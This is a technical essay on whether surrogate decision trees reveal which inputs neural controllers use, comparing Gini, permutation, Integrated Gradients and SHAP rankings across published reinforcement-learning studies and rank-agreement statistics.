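In 2020, Ding and colleagues compared importance scores for a hand-written controller with scores for trees that imitated it. The controller lands the simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander using eight inputs. It calculates two quantities, one for correcting the craft's angle and one for its hover, then uses them to choose an engine.

The imitators were soft decision trees. Each node multiplies all the inputs by weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of going left or right. Ding and colleagues scored the inputs in three ways: adding up the weights along a state's path through the tree, doing the same but counting confident branches more heavily, and taking the gradient of the tree's output. None of these is Gini importance, permutation importance or Integrated Gradients, although the third method uses the same gradients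 as Integrated Gradients.

They first compared the controller with trees of depth 3, 5 and 7, which matched its actions in 87.35%, 95.23% and 97.50% of cases. The trees' importance scores over an episode differed significantly from each other and from the controller's. Some of this difference could be because each policy chose its own actions and so could reach different states.

The next comparison removed that problem by scoring three trees of depth 5 on the same recorded episode. The trees had the same training settings and matched the controller's actions in 95.88%, 97.93% and 97.79% of cases. Their scores still differed considerably with all three methods. Ding and colleagues present these results only as plots, so the size of the disagreement is hard to judge.

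The paper does give numbers for a related comparison of the trees' weights, using a distance that is smaller for more similar trees. It proposes cascading trees, in which one soft tree combines the inputs into a few new quantities and a second tree chooses the action from them.

| Imitator of the lunar lander | Distance to another imitator | Distance to the hand-written controller | Distance to a random tree |
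|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, depth 4 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Cascading trees, depths 2 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Cascading trees, depths 3 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The imitators resembled one another more than they resembled the controller. Their weights were hardly closer to the controller's than to those of a random tree, and the weights of the largest cascading trees were slightly further from the controller's. On cart-pole, the imitators were much more alike, with distances of 0.07 to 0.21, but there was no hand-written tree to compare them with.

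Ding and colleagues conclude that imitation by trees is not a suitable way to interpret the original controller. Their results are good evidence against reading importance from a soft tree's weights, but weaker evidence about the controller's inputs. Two trees can take identical actions with different weights, for example if one checks a condition it doesn't need. The hand-written controller's own scores have the same weakness, because they depend on how Ding and colleagues turned its code into a tree. Knowing the rule tells us which inputs the controller reads and how its action responds to them, but it doesn't determine a single correct set of importance scores.

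The paper's soft trees show how much a combination of inputs can matter. To make the trees easier to read, the paper keeps only the input with the largest weight at each node. On cart-pole, this reduced the fidelity of the depth-3 trees from 94.5% to 50.0% and their average return from 500 to 42.5. The loss comes from this crude simplification, not from testing one input at a time, since Vos and Verwer's four-leaf tree also tests one input at a time and balances the pole almost perfectly.

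Later tests have used other standards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey et al., 2023) used a small grid world with a known optimal policy, but calculated exact Shapley values, not the three measures compared here. *XRL-Bench* (2024) compares explanation methods for trained policies using fidelity tests, some of which perturb inputs, instead of a known rule. In those tests, Integrated Gradients performed about as well as two methods based on Shapley values, and all three did better than methods that score inputs by perturbing them. Fidelity tests can show that the highly ranked inputs affect the policy's output. In the temperature controller, though, changing either input has a large effect, so a ranking could pass without revealing that the action depends only on the difference between them.

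## Does a tree that imitates a neural controller reveal that controller's inputs?

A surrogate tree can imitate a neural controller closely and still depend on different inputs. The tree's importance scores apply to the network only if both respond to the inputs in the same way. Engineers fit surrogates anyway because Gini importance cannot be computed for a network and a small tree is much easier to read than the network.

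### From recorded states to a tree

The simplest way to make a surrogate is behavioural cloning, in which the tree learns only from the states the network visits and the actions it takes there. Once the tree is in control, one wrong action can lead to a state unlike any in its training data, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that an imitator with error rate *ε* on the original policy's states can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps. In a 500-step cart-pole episode with an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 250 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.5 if errors did not compound.

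Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first tree learns from the network's episodes. That tree then runs the system, the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would take, and the next tree learns from all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the engineer keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on this with the VIPER algorithm, which samples each training state in proportion to how much the estimated return of the network's action exceeds that of the worst action. States where a wrong push would drop the pole therefore appear more often than states where either push would work. In the game Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for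 Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that even VIPER's trees are not the best compromise between size and performance.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 imitators, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. DAgger produced better imitators than behavioral cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. The imitators almost always matched the original network's return on the simple tasks, but on average fell short of it on the robots and Atari games.

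The training states also affect the importance scores. An input that matters only when the pole is about to fall will probably have a higher Gini score in a VIPER tree than in a cloned one, even if both imitate the same network, because more training states reach the splits on that input. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, point out that DAgger can add states that the network would never encounter, and that these still influence the tree's structure.

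### Why high fidelity can hide the wrong inputs

Suppose a neural controller drives a car and ignores one of its inputs, the state of the dashboard's brake light. In 1,000 recorded frames, it brakes ten times for ten frames each, and the light turns on and off one frame after the brakes do. A tree that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the network only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so its fidelity is 98%. If further splits made the tree match the network on every frame, the split on the light would still have 79% of the Gini importance. If the one-split tree drove the car, it would never brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

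The brake light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). They trained neural networks to imitate other neural networks on five tasks, including Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Some imitators received the original network's previous action as an extra input, and others did not. Both kinds had almost no error on held-out recordings, but when they took control, the imitators with the extra input earned less reward or needed many more demonstrations to do as well. In Pong, they played worse than the other imitators even though they predicted the original network's moves more accurately.

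In Mountain Car, the two inputs that determined the original policy's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about that action. The previous action, which had no influence on the choice, carried 0.654 bits. Trees choose their splits by a similar measure of information, so a tree trained to imitate the policy could easily rank the previous action above one of the real causes.

De Haan and colleagues also tried to find the causes statistically, by calculating how much information each input added once the previous state and action were known. Each of the three inputs added almost nothing, at most 0.027 bits, because the previous state and action determine the current state in this task. The recordings alone were therefore not enough to identify which inputs the original policy used.

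An engineer can test whether the network uses the brake light by switching the light on and off in a recorded state, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the network's action changes. DAgger varies the inputs indirectly. A tree that relies on the light will drive towards hazards with the light off, and the network will label those states "brake", which weakens the correlation between the light and braking. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger needed hundreds of labels on Mountain Car and tens of thousands on a hopping robot to recover good performance. That many labels would be hard to get from a human driver but are easy to get from a network. DAgger can't help with exact copies, such as the two identical sensors in the previous section, because their readings also agree in every new state.

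Fidelity also depends on the states used to measure it. For Mountain Car, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures agreement on an even grid of 100 positions by 100 speeds. Position and speed are uncorrelated on such a grid, so a tree that had substituted one for the other would match the controller poorly. With many inputs, a grid like this would need too many points to be practical.

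A high return does not show that the tree and the network use the same inputs either. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with a single split from a cart-pole network, and it achieved the maximum return of 200. A single split can test only one of the network's four inputs. That input has 100% of the tree's Gini importance, even if the network also uses the other three.

### A surrogate for a power-grid controller

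*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) compared the inputs of a neural controller with those of its surrogates on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller relieves overloaded lines by switching equipment between busbars, the conductors that connect lines, generators and loads inside a substation. It chooses from 219 actions. Its inputs include the loading of each line, where 1 is the line's thermal limit, and topology variables, which record the busbar each piece of equipment is connected to.

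They trained the surrogates only on states in which at least one line's loading exceeded 0.85. For each state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities instead of recording its most probable action, so one state could appear with conflicting labels. They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 trees. They do not describe any DAgger-style rounds. They then ran each controller on 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks.

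| Controller | Agreement with the network's most probable action | Full episodes completed | Mean reward | Top input by permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 37 | 4,530 | Loading of line 11 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 | 5,584 | Busbar of element 8 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 | 5,581 | Busbar of element 8 |
| No action | – | 3 | 1,821 | – |

By Gini importance, 14 of the decision tree's top 20 inputs were topology variables and only two were line loadings. Permutation importance can also be applied to the network. By that measure, line loadings were the most important group of inputs for the network, while topology variables were the most important for both surrogates. Dmitruka and Freivalds do not state which score they measured after shuffling the inputs, so the permutation rankings could reflect effects on the choice of action or on the return.

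Always choosing one action would probably achieve most of the tree's 78.3% agreement with the network. One leaf holds 89.6% of the samples and always chooses action 147, which reconfigures one substation. If the test states fall into the leaves in the same proportions, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 points of the agreement, so a rule that always chose action 147 would agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time, which is more than the forest does. The tree's choice was among the network's three most probable actions in 99.9% of states. But most of the smaller leaves near the top of the tree choose action 67, so this may only show that the network usually rates actions 147 and 67 highly.

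The surrogates also control the grid differently from the network, since each completed 22 more episodes. Over all 100 episodes, the tree ran for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804, even though their agreement with the network on recorded states differed by 15 points. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to performance in closed loop. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the surrogates did better partly because they always take the same action in the same state, while the network sometimes samples a poor action. They report only one set of results for the network, so it is unclear how much of its disadvantage would remain if it always took its most probable action.

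### What could have changed the ranking

Using Gini importance for the trees and another measure for the network is unlikely to explain why the rankings differ, because they also differ when permutation importance is used for all three models. The difference is probably not specific to one tree either, because it also appears with the forest, although both surrogates learned from the same data. The study did not test the effects of the very large leaf, correlation among the inputs, filtering the states or sampling the labels.

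Filtering narrows the range of the line loadings. Every recorded state has a line near its limit, so the tree gains nothing from separating safe grids from stressed ones. This is unlikely to explain everything, because the network also trained mainly on stressed states, and the loadings of individual lines still vary within them. Fitting a second tree to unfiltered states would show how much the filter matters.

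Sampling the labels made them noisy. At the end of training, the network's choices had an entropy of about 1.40, roughly that of an even choice among four actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider this noise the likely reason for the forest's lower agreement, but they did not fit surrogates to the network's most probable actions for comparison. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the rankings. Continuous inputs gain more Gini importance from noise than inputs with only a few values do (see the section on Gini importance), so noise should favour the line loadings over the topology variables. The noise could still have hidden weaker effects of the loadings, because a tree limited to 100 leaves splits where the pattern is clearest.

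The large leaf limits what we can learn from the tree's Gini ranking. It is in the top three levels of the tree, so at most three splits lie above it, and all the others act on the remaining 10.4% of the samples. At least 17 of the top 20 inputs therefore got their scores entirely from those samples. The tree does not use any input to distinguish between samples inside the large leaf, but the network may. Actions 147 and 67 appear about 2,700 and 1,540 times in the recordings, so action 147 makes up at most 64% of the labels. This means that at least about 29% of the labels in the large leaf are other actions. Some of these are sampling noise, but others could be decisions that the network based on line loadings.

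Correlation between the topology variables and the line loadings seems the most plausible main cause. For a given pattern of generation and demand, the connections inside the substations determine how much power each line carries. The topology variables also record the controller's earlier switching, so a tree could learn which action usually follows a given configuration without testing the loadings that prompted the controller to act. This would be easier for the tree because one split can test a busbar assignment, while approximating a weighted sum of several loadings would take many.

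The network's permutation scores fit this explanation, but shuffling one line's loading creates combinations of inputs that are physically impossible on the grid. A more informative test would be to change the busbar assignments in the simulator, let it recalculate the loadings, and then give the network the old loadings with the new assignments and the new loadings with the old assignments. These combinations would also be physically impossible, but they would show which group of inputs determines the action when the two disagree.

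### A battery controller and its surrogate tree

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines surrogate trees with a test that removes inputs. Its neural controllers charge and discharge the battery of an office building with solar panels, using 21 inputs that include prices, weather and forecasts. The best controller, trained with the A2C method, earned 568 euros more than the existing control system on the test data.

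Butt and colleagues grouped the network's actions into charging, idling and discharging, and fitted a tree with at most five levels. The tree's main inputs were the battery's charge level, the battery's power, the current electricity price, the price forecast for 30 minutes ahead and humidity. As a controller, the tree earned only 29 euros more than the existing system, about 5% of the network's gain. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that surrogate trees perform poorly when they approximate the original policy badly, which seems to have happened here. Butt and colleagues don't report how often the tree agreed with the network, so it is unclear whether the tree often chose the wrong action or the loss came mainly from reducing a continuous current to three options.

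They also fitted a tree to the same A2C controller's actions on simulated data from another building model, without retraining the controller. That tree relied mainly on the battery's charge level and solar generation. Solar generation was not among the first tree's main inputs. Since the controller was unchanged, the difference must come from the states it visited and the fitting of the trees. This is stronger evidence against using a surrogate to infer which inputs a network uses than the power-grid comparison, where the surrogates also behaved differently from the network.

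Butt and colleagues tested the inputs by removing them one at a time and training new controllers. The table shows the gains in euros for A2C and for PPO, another training method.

| Input removed | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| Battery charge level | −294 | −368 |
| Solar generation | 357 | 62 |
| Current demand | 591 | 436 |
| Electricity price | 31 | 310 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |
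| Price forecast | 332 | 212 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |

The paper presents these results as consistent with the trees. The charge level, for example, is at the top of the A2C tree, and removing it caused A2C's largest loss. But removing humidity cost A2C almost exactly as much as removing the electricity price, which is hard to believe for a battery that makes money by trading electricity. Removing either input improved PPO's result. The table has one figure per combination and no measure of how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a few hundred euros may be due to chance. PPO's loss of 9,237 euros seems more likely to reflect a failed training run than the value of a demand forecast.

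This test retrains the controller, so it would be weak evidence about the original one even with repeated runs. An engineer could have checked the tree more directly by changing humidity in recorded states and seeing whether the original A2C controller's current changed.

### When the tree becomes the controller

The mismatch between tree and network stops mattering if the engineer replaces the network with the tree. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using models that people can read in the first place. A perfect explanation of a network would make the network unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She also warns that even an almost perfect imitation may use completely different inputs from the original. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants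 will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

This argument is strong for the power grid because the tree outperformed the network and has only 199 nodes, so an operator could use it and read its rules. The forest performed no better and has 190,628 nodes, too many to read. Dmitruka and Freivalds also prefer the single tree, but they would add safety filters and a conservative fallback. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit, and they worry that rules based mainly on topology may fail when the same configuration occurs under different electrical conditions.

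A tree is also easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong and used a theorem prover to check whether it could ever lose. The prover found a case in which the paddle moves back and forth near the edge and may miss the ball. They added one node and then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so an engineer who deploys a surrogate has to test the surrogate itself rather than rely on tests of the network.

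Rudin also argues that readable models usually perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities. Her evidence comes from predictions in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and results for controllers are mixed. In *Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control*, Cho and Park (2021) reduced a neural controller for an office building's cooling system to a tree of at most four levels. Over three days, the rules cut energy use by 29.1% and the network cut it by 31.9%, both compared with the existing control. Many operators would probably accept the slightly smaller saving for rules they can apply by hand. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree by Bastani and colleagues earned a reward of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes, too many for most people to follow. The battery controller's tree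 was small enough to read but lost almost all of the gain.

If the tree goes into service, its splits show exactly which inputs it tests and when. Its Gini scores need more careful interpretation because they still reflect the states used for training. In the power-grid study, those were stressed states from the network's episodes, but in service the tree's own actions will influence which states the grid reaches. The engineer should record those states and measure how often each split changes the action in them.

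## How can a tree's ranking be compared with a neural network's?

A tree's Gini ranking and a network's Integrated Gradients (IG) ranking can differ because the two models use different inputs, or because the two measures score the same use of an input differently. Permutation importance works on both models, so it can separate these causes.

### One measure on both models

Gini importance needs a tree's splits and Integrated Gradients needs gradients, so only four of the six combinations of model and measure are possible. The table shows those four for two controllers from the section on known rules. In the copy controller, *u* = *x*₁, and a second sensor, *x*₂, always gives the same reading as *x*₁. In the emergency controller, *u* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, where *x*₁ is always 1 or −1 and *x*₂ is a rare but large correction.

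Suppose a network computes each rule exactly. A forest imitates the copy controller, with half of its trees splitting on one sensor and half on the other, and a tree with six leaves reproduces the emergency controller exactly. Each cell gives the score of *x*₁ and then of *x*₂. Permutation importance is the mean squared change in the model's own action.

| Controller | Model | Gini | Permutation | IG |
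|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Forest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | – |
| Copy | Network | – | 2, 0 | 0.80, 0 |
| Emergency | Tree | 1, 2.5 | 2, 5 | – |
| Emergency | Network | – | 2, 5 | 1, 0.5 |

For the copy controller, permutation importance ranks the inputs differently in the forest and the network, so the models themselves differ. The forest uses both sensors, while the network uses one. For the emergency controller, permutation importance gives the tree and the network the same scores, so the disagreement between Gini importance and Integrated Gradients comes from the measures. It arises here because the engineer averages absolute attributions. With squared attributions, Integrated Gradients would also give 1 and 2.5.

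Both causes can be present at once. The engineer can then compare Gini importance with permutation importance on the tree, and permutation importance with Integrated Gradients on the network, to see how much the choice of measure matters for each model.

Permutation importance must use the same score for both models, and the change in each model's own action after an input is shuffled is a good choice. Agreement with the network's recorded actions is less suitable because an imperfect tree disagrees with some of them before any shuffling, and shuffling can correct its mistakes as well as cause new ones. If the network outputs a torque and the tree chooses among three levels, the engineer should convert the torque to those levels before computing the score.

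A difference in permutation scores could still come from shuffled states that never occur in operation, where the tree and the network may extrapolate differently. To check this, the engineer can give both models the same shuffled states and count how often their actions match. If they match in 98% of the recorded states and 98% of the shuffled ones, the share of actions changed by shuffling can differ between the models by at most 4 percentage points. If they match in only 70% of the shuffled states, the models may rank the inputs differently even though they behave almost identically in normal operation.

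### Preparing the two rankings

An input's score depends on how much that input varies, so the engineer should score both models on the same visited states. Gini scores normally come from the tree's training states, which may include states that only DAgger or VIPER added. The engineer can score the tree on other states by passing them down the finished tree and recomputing the impurity reduction at each split.

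The rankings are comparable only if both models receive the same inputs, which is not the case if the tree receives the temperature error and the network receives the temperature and its target. Input scaling matters mainly because it changes which physical values an all-zero baseline represents in Integrated Gradients, so it is safer to specify the baseline in physical units.

The measures should also explain the same output. A tree fitted to left and right pushes explains the choice of push, while Integrated Gradients explains a number, such as the difference between two logits. Fitting a regression tree to that difference removes the mismatch. If a controller has several actuators, the engineer should compare the rankings one actuator at a time.

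Correlated inputs should be scored as a group because their individual scores can depend on arbitrary choices by the learning algorithm. The engineer should choose the groups before looking at the scores, to avoid choosing ones that make the rankings agree. For Gini importance, a group's score is the sum of its inputs' scores. For permutation importance, the engineer shuffles the group's inputs together. For Integrated Gradients, the engineer must add the signed attributions within each state before taking the absolute value. In the earlier temperature controller, this gives the temperature and its target a joint score of 0.8, the average size of the action. Adding their absolute attributions instead would give 16.

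The next step is to turn the attributions into one global score per input. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (Yelmen, Alver and colleagues, 2024) did this for networks that predict schizophrenia from 290,522 genetic positions. It divided each person's absolute attributions by their sum and averaged the results over people, so everyone counted equally. In a controller, the same method would give a routine decision as much weight as an emergency. For the emergency controller in the table, it would reduce the share of *x*₂ from 33% to 8%.

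It makes sense to compare ranks first, because importance shares depend so much on the averaging that they can differ even when the rankings match, as in the earlier torque example.

The engineer should repeat the comparison to see how stable each ranking is. Yelmen and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points. They multiplied each position's average score by the share of networks in which its score passed a threshold, which lowers the ranking of positions that scored highly in only a few networks. They also treated strongly correlated positions as one signal when different networks gave high scores to different ones.

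For a controller already in service, repeats of the comparison should keep the same network and vary the recorded episodes, the shuffles, the baseline and the random seed used to fit the tree. The repeats also show how much agreement between rankings to expect. If the rankings from two trees fitted to different episodes agree only moderately, moderate agreement between a tree's ranking and the network's is not evidence that the network uses different inputs from the tree.

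Choosing a baseline is harder because there is usually no correct ranking to test it against. Yelmen and colleagues tried three and kept the all-zero baseline, which gave more true associations and fewer false ones in preliminary tests. Without such a test, the engineer can report the ranking for each baseline that provides a sensible comparison for the controller.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

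Suppose the two methods rank the cart-pole inputs as follows.

| Rank | Tree, by Gini importance | Network, by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pole's angular velocity | Pole's angle |
| 2 | Pole's angle | Pole's angular velocity |
| 3 | Cart velocity | Cart position |
| 4 | Cart position | Cart velocity |

Spearman's rho measures how far inputs move between the rankings. If *d* is an input's change in rank and *n* is the number of inputs, then

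*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's rho measures how closely the tree's ranking matches the network's. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If each of four inputs moves by one place between the rankings, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and rho is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of inputs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the six pairs here, four are in the same order and two are in opposite orders, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

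Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked inputs that the two rankings have in common. In this example, the top-1 overlap is 0 and the top-2 overlap is 1. An engineer who can afford only one backup sensor would therefore choose a different one depending on the ranking used, but an engineer who can afford two would choose the same pair from either ranking.

Rank-biased overlap combines the overlaps at every depth and gives the most weight to the top. The overlap at depth *k* has weight (1 − *p*)*p*^(*k*−1), where the user chooses *p* between 0 and 1. The weight left after the last place in a short list goes to the final overlap, which is 1 if both rankings contain the same inputs. With *p* = 0.5, the example scores 0.46. With *p* = 0.9, it scores 0.87, but so much weight lies beyond the fourth place that even two opposite rankings would score 0.78. A high *p* is therefore unsuitable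 for a controller with few inputs.

With only four inputs, fairly good agreement can easily happen by chance. The next table shows how many of the 24 possible orders agree with the tree's ranking at least as well as the network's does.

| Statistic | Value | Orders that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.6 | 5 of 24 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 9 of 24 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 24 of 24 |
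| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 4 of 24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.46 | 8 of 24 |

With four inputs, a random order would reach a rho of at least 0.6 about 21% of the time and match perfectly about 4% of the time, so even a perfect match would not be strong statistical evidence that the rankings are related.

Rho and tau also count swaps between unimportant inputs. If neither model uses the cart's position or velocity, both inputs should have scores near zero, and their order is arbitrary. The engineer can rank them as tied when repeated runs show no clear difference between their scores. With the standard corrections for ties, rho in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.78 and tau from 0.33 to 0.6. The rankings then differ only in the order of the pole's angle and angular velocity, which matter more to the engineer.

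### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods conflict and what people do about it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. Most said that methods disagree if they give different top inputs, a different order among those inputs, or different signs, where one method shows an input raising the output and another shows it lowering the output. But 24 of the 25 did not consider the values from different methods directly comparable, which is another reason to start with ranks.

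They turned these answers into six metrics. Two are Spearman's rho and feature agreement, their name for top-*k* overlap. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of input pairs that both lists put in the same order. It is 0.67 in the cart-pole example, and carries the same information as Kendall's tau when there are no ties. Rank agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts only top inputs that have the same rank in both lists, and it is 0 at every depth in the cart-pole example. The other two metrics also require matching signs, so they cannot be used with Gini or permutation importance, which do not indicate a direction.

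Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for explaining single predictions, including Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and a version of SHAP. They did not test Gini or permutation importance, and they did not apply the gradient methods to tree models. One of their datasets had seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs on some predictions. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. Their disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with simple linear classifiers.

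Plain gradients consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients, while gradients multiplied by the input values consistently agreed with it. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients can both be correct even when they disagree. For example, if the torque is 3*a* + *b*, and *a* is 0.1 above its baseline and *b* is 1 above its baseline, the gradients are 3 and 1 but the attributions are 0.3 and 1. A small further change in *a* would affect the torque more than the same change in *b*, but *b* has contributed more to the current torque.

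Krishna and colleagues suggest that when a model is complex, different methods may give different false explanations of it. That may happen, but the torque example shows that disagreement alone is not evidence that it does. Krishna and colleagues' rank correlations are for single predictions, and global rankings may agree better because averaging over many states removes some of the variation.

In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When they saw a disagreement, they chose the SHAP explanation in 66.7% of the cases where it was available, and gradients multiplied by inputs in only 7.0%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and a belief that SHAP and a similar method suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence of which inputs the model used. Choosing by intuition is especially risky for a controller,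 because engineers often want an explanation to find out whether the controller has learned something unexpected.

According to the paper's introduction, 86% of responses involved arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations. This figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven relied on personal preferences, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

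A later reply, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, with the user controlling how much disagreement remains. This could make a new controller easier to explain, but it changes the controller, so it can't settle a disagreement about an existing one. Agreement is also weaker evidence when training has rewarded it, because the methods could still share a blind spot, such as a baseline that hides the effect of a constant setpoint.

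### Measured agreement in other fields

The closest agreement between permutation importance and Integrated Gradients comes from quantum physics. In *Noise-Robust Quantum State Characterization for Remote State Preparation with Deep Learning*, Tang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct the polarisation of photons from 12 photon counts and the measurement time. They scored seven groups of these inputs on 346 test samples. Larger groups tend to score higher, so they subtracted the average score of 20 random groups of the same size from each group's score.

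The two rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.893 (95% confidence interval 0.750 to 0.964), and the same two groups came first and second in both. If the groups shared no inputs, only 31 of the 5,040 possible orders would match at least this well. However, some groups do share inputs, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and Tang and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as descriptive. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of test samples but not for how retraining the network might change the result.

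Tang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell when one internal component of the network did not receive a group of inputs. Ranking the groups by this drop gave correlations of −0.536 with permutation importance and −0.679 with Integrated Gradients. An input can therefore matter much more to one part of a network than to its final output, so an engineer comparing a network with a tree needs scores for the whole network.

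In an older study, *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) found much less agreement between permutation importance and Integrated Gradients. They trained networks to estimate how much a treatment would change each individual's outcome. They simulated the outcomes, so they knew which inputs determined the treatment's effect, and measured the share of importance that each method assigned to those inputs. Across four datasets with 39 to 100 inputs, Integrated Gradients and SHAP scored nearly the same, while permutation importance scored substantially lower.

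Crabbé and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between the methods, so their result is not directly comparable with the 0.893 from Tang and colleagues. They also count the inputs used by the simulation as the correct ones, although a network could have learned to use others. But all the methods scored the same networks, so the gap between them must come from the measures. Yelmen and colleagues also ran Integrated Gradients and permutation importance on the same networks, using simulated traits with known genetic causes. Integrated Gradients gave fewer false positives under their strict threshold, but they do not report a correlation between the rankings either.

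The available comparison for Gini importance changes both the model and the measure. *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) introduces a neural network that works like a decision tree but learns all its thresholds together by gradient-based training. The network ignores an input if all of that input's thresholds fall outside the range of the data. The researchers trained it ten times on each of four datasets, ranked the inputs by how rarely it ignored them, and compared this ranking with an ordinary tree's Gini ranking.

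Kendall's tau ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Yang and colleagues call this a moderate correlation overall, which seems generous. The 0.0 comes from a dataset on patient survival with only three inputs. In all ten runs, the neural tree used only the input that the ordinary tree ranked second. It was more accurate than the ordinary tree, at 70.9% against 66.1%, but a standard neural network also scored 70.9%, so both may have predicted the more common outcome for almost every patient. In that case, the neural tree's ranking would be weak evidence of which inputs matter.

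The low correlations could arise because the two models use different inputs or because their importance was measured in different ways. Permutation scores for both models would have helped separate these explanations.

None of the models in these four studies is a controller. Their inputs came from fixed datasets, so their outputs did not affect later inputs. A controller's actions can create correlations between its inputs and hold some nearly constant, and both effects could change how well the measures agree.

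### A compressed-air controller

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* compares rankings for a controller, but with other measures. Its neural controllers set the output of one or three air compressors. Their inputs are the system's pressure, the current level of each compressor, and forecasts of air demand for the next one, three or five steps, each lasting five seconds.

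The study ranked the inputs by their average absolute gradients over 800 random states and by their average absolute SHAP values over 120 random states. It also plotted the controller's response to different demand forecasts at five fixed pressures. These plots do not rank the inputs, but they show that at lower pressures the controller increased the compressors' output as the forecast rose. In the three-compressor versions, the increase included jumps, which suggests that the controller was bringing in another compressor.

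Both measures ranked pressure first in all four versions of the controller, and they usually ranked the demand forecast for the next step second. In the version with three compressors and three forecasts, however, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above that forecast, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all the compressor levels. The study describes the rankings as "largely consistent" but gives no rank correlation. The smallest version has only three inputs, so two random rankings would be identical one time in six.

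The gradients ranked pressure further ahead of the other inputs than SHAP did. Scaling may explain part of this, because after normalisation pressure ranged from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecasts went up to about 1. A gradient measures the effect per unit of an input, but a SHAP value also reflects how far the input is from its usual values. If the controller responded equally steeply to pressure and a forecast, their gradients would be equal, but pressure would have smaller SHAP values because it varies less.

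The SHAP values also explain the sum of the compressors' outputs, so an input that shifts work from one compressor to another could get a low value even if the controller relies on it. Ranking the inputs separately for each compressor would show whether this happened. Because the study used random states, we don't know whether the two measures would agree as closely on the states the controller visits in operation.

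The study also calculated SHAP values for a controller after only five rounds of training. The level of compressor 1 ranked first, ahead of pressure. The authors call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once a controller has learned a plausible strategy. This conclusion seems too strong, because a poorly trained controller may really depend on the wrong input, and a ranking that reveals this would be useful. They could have checked whether this controller depended on the compressor level by changing that level while holding the other inputs fixed and measuring how much the controller's output changed.

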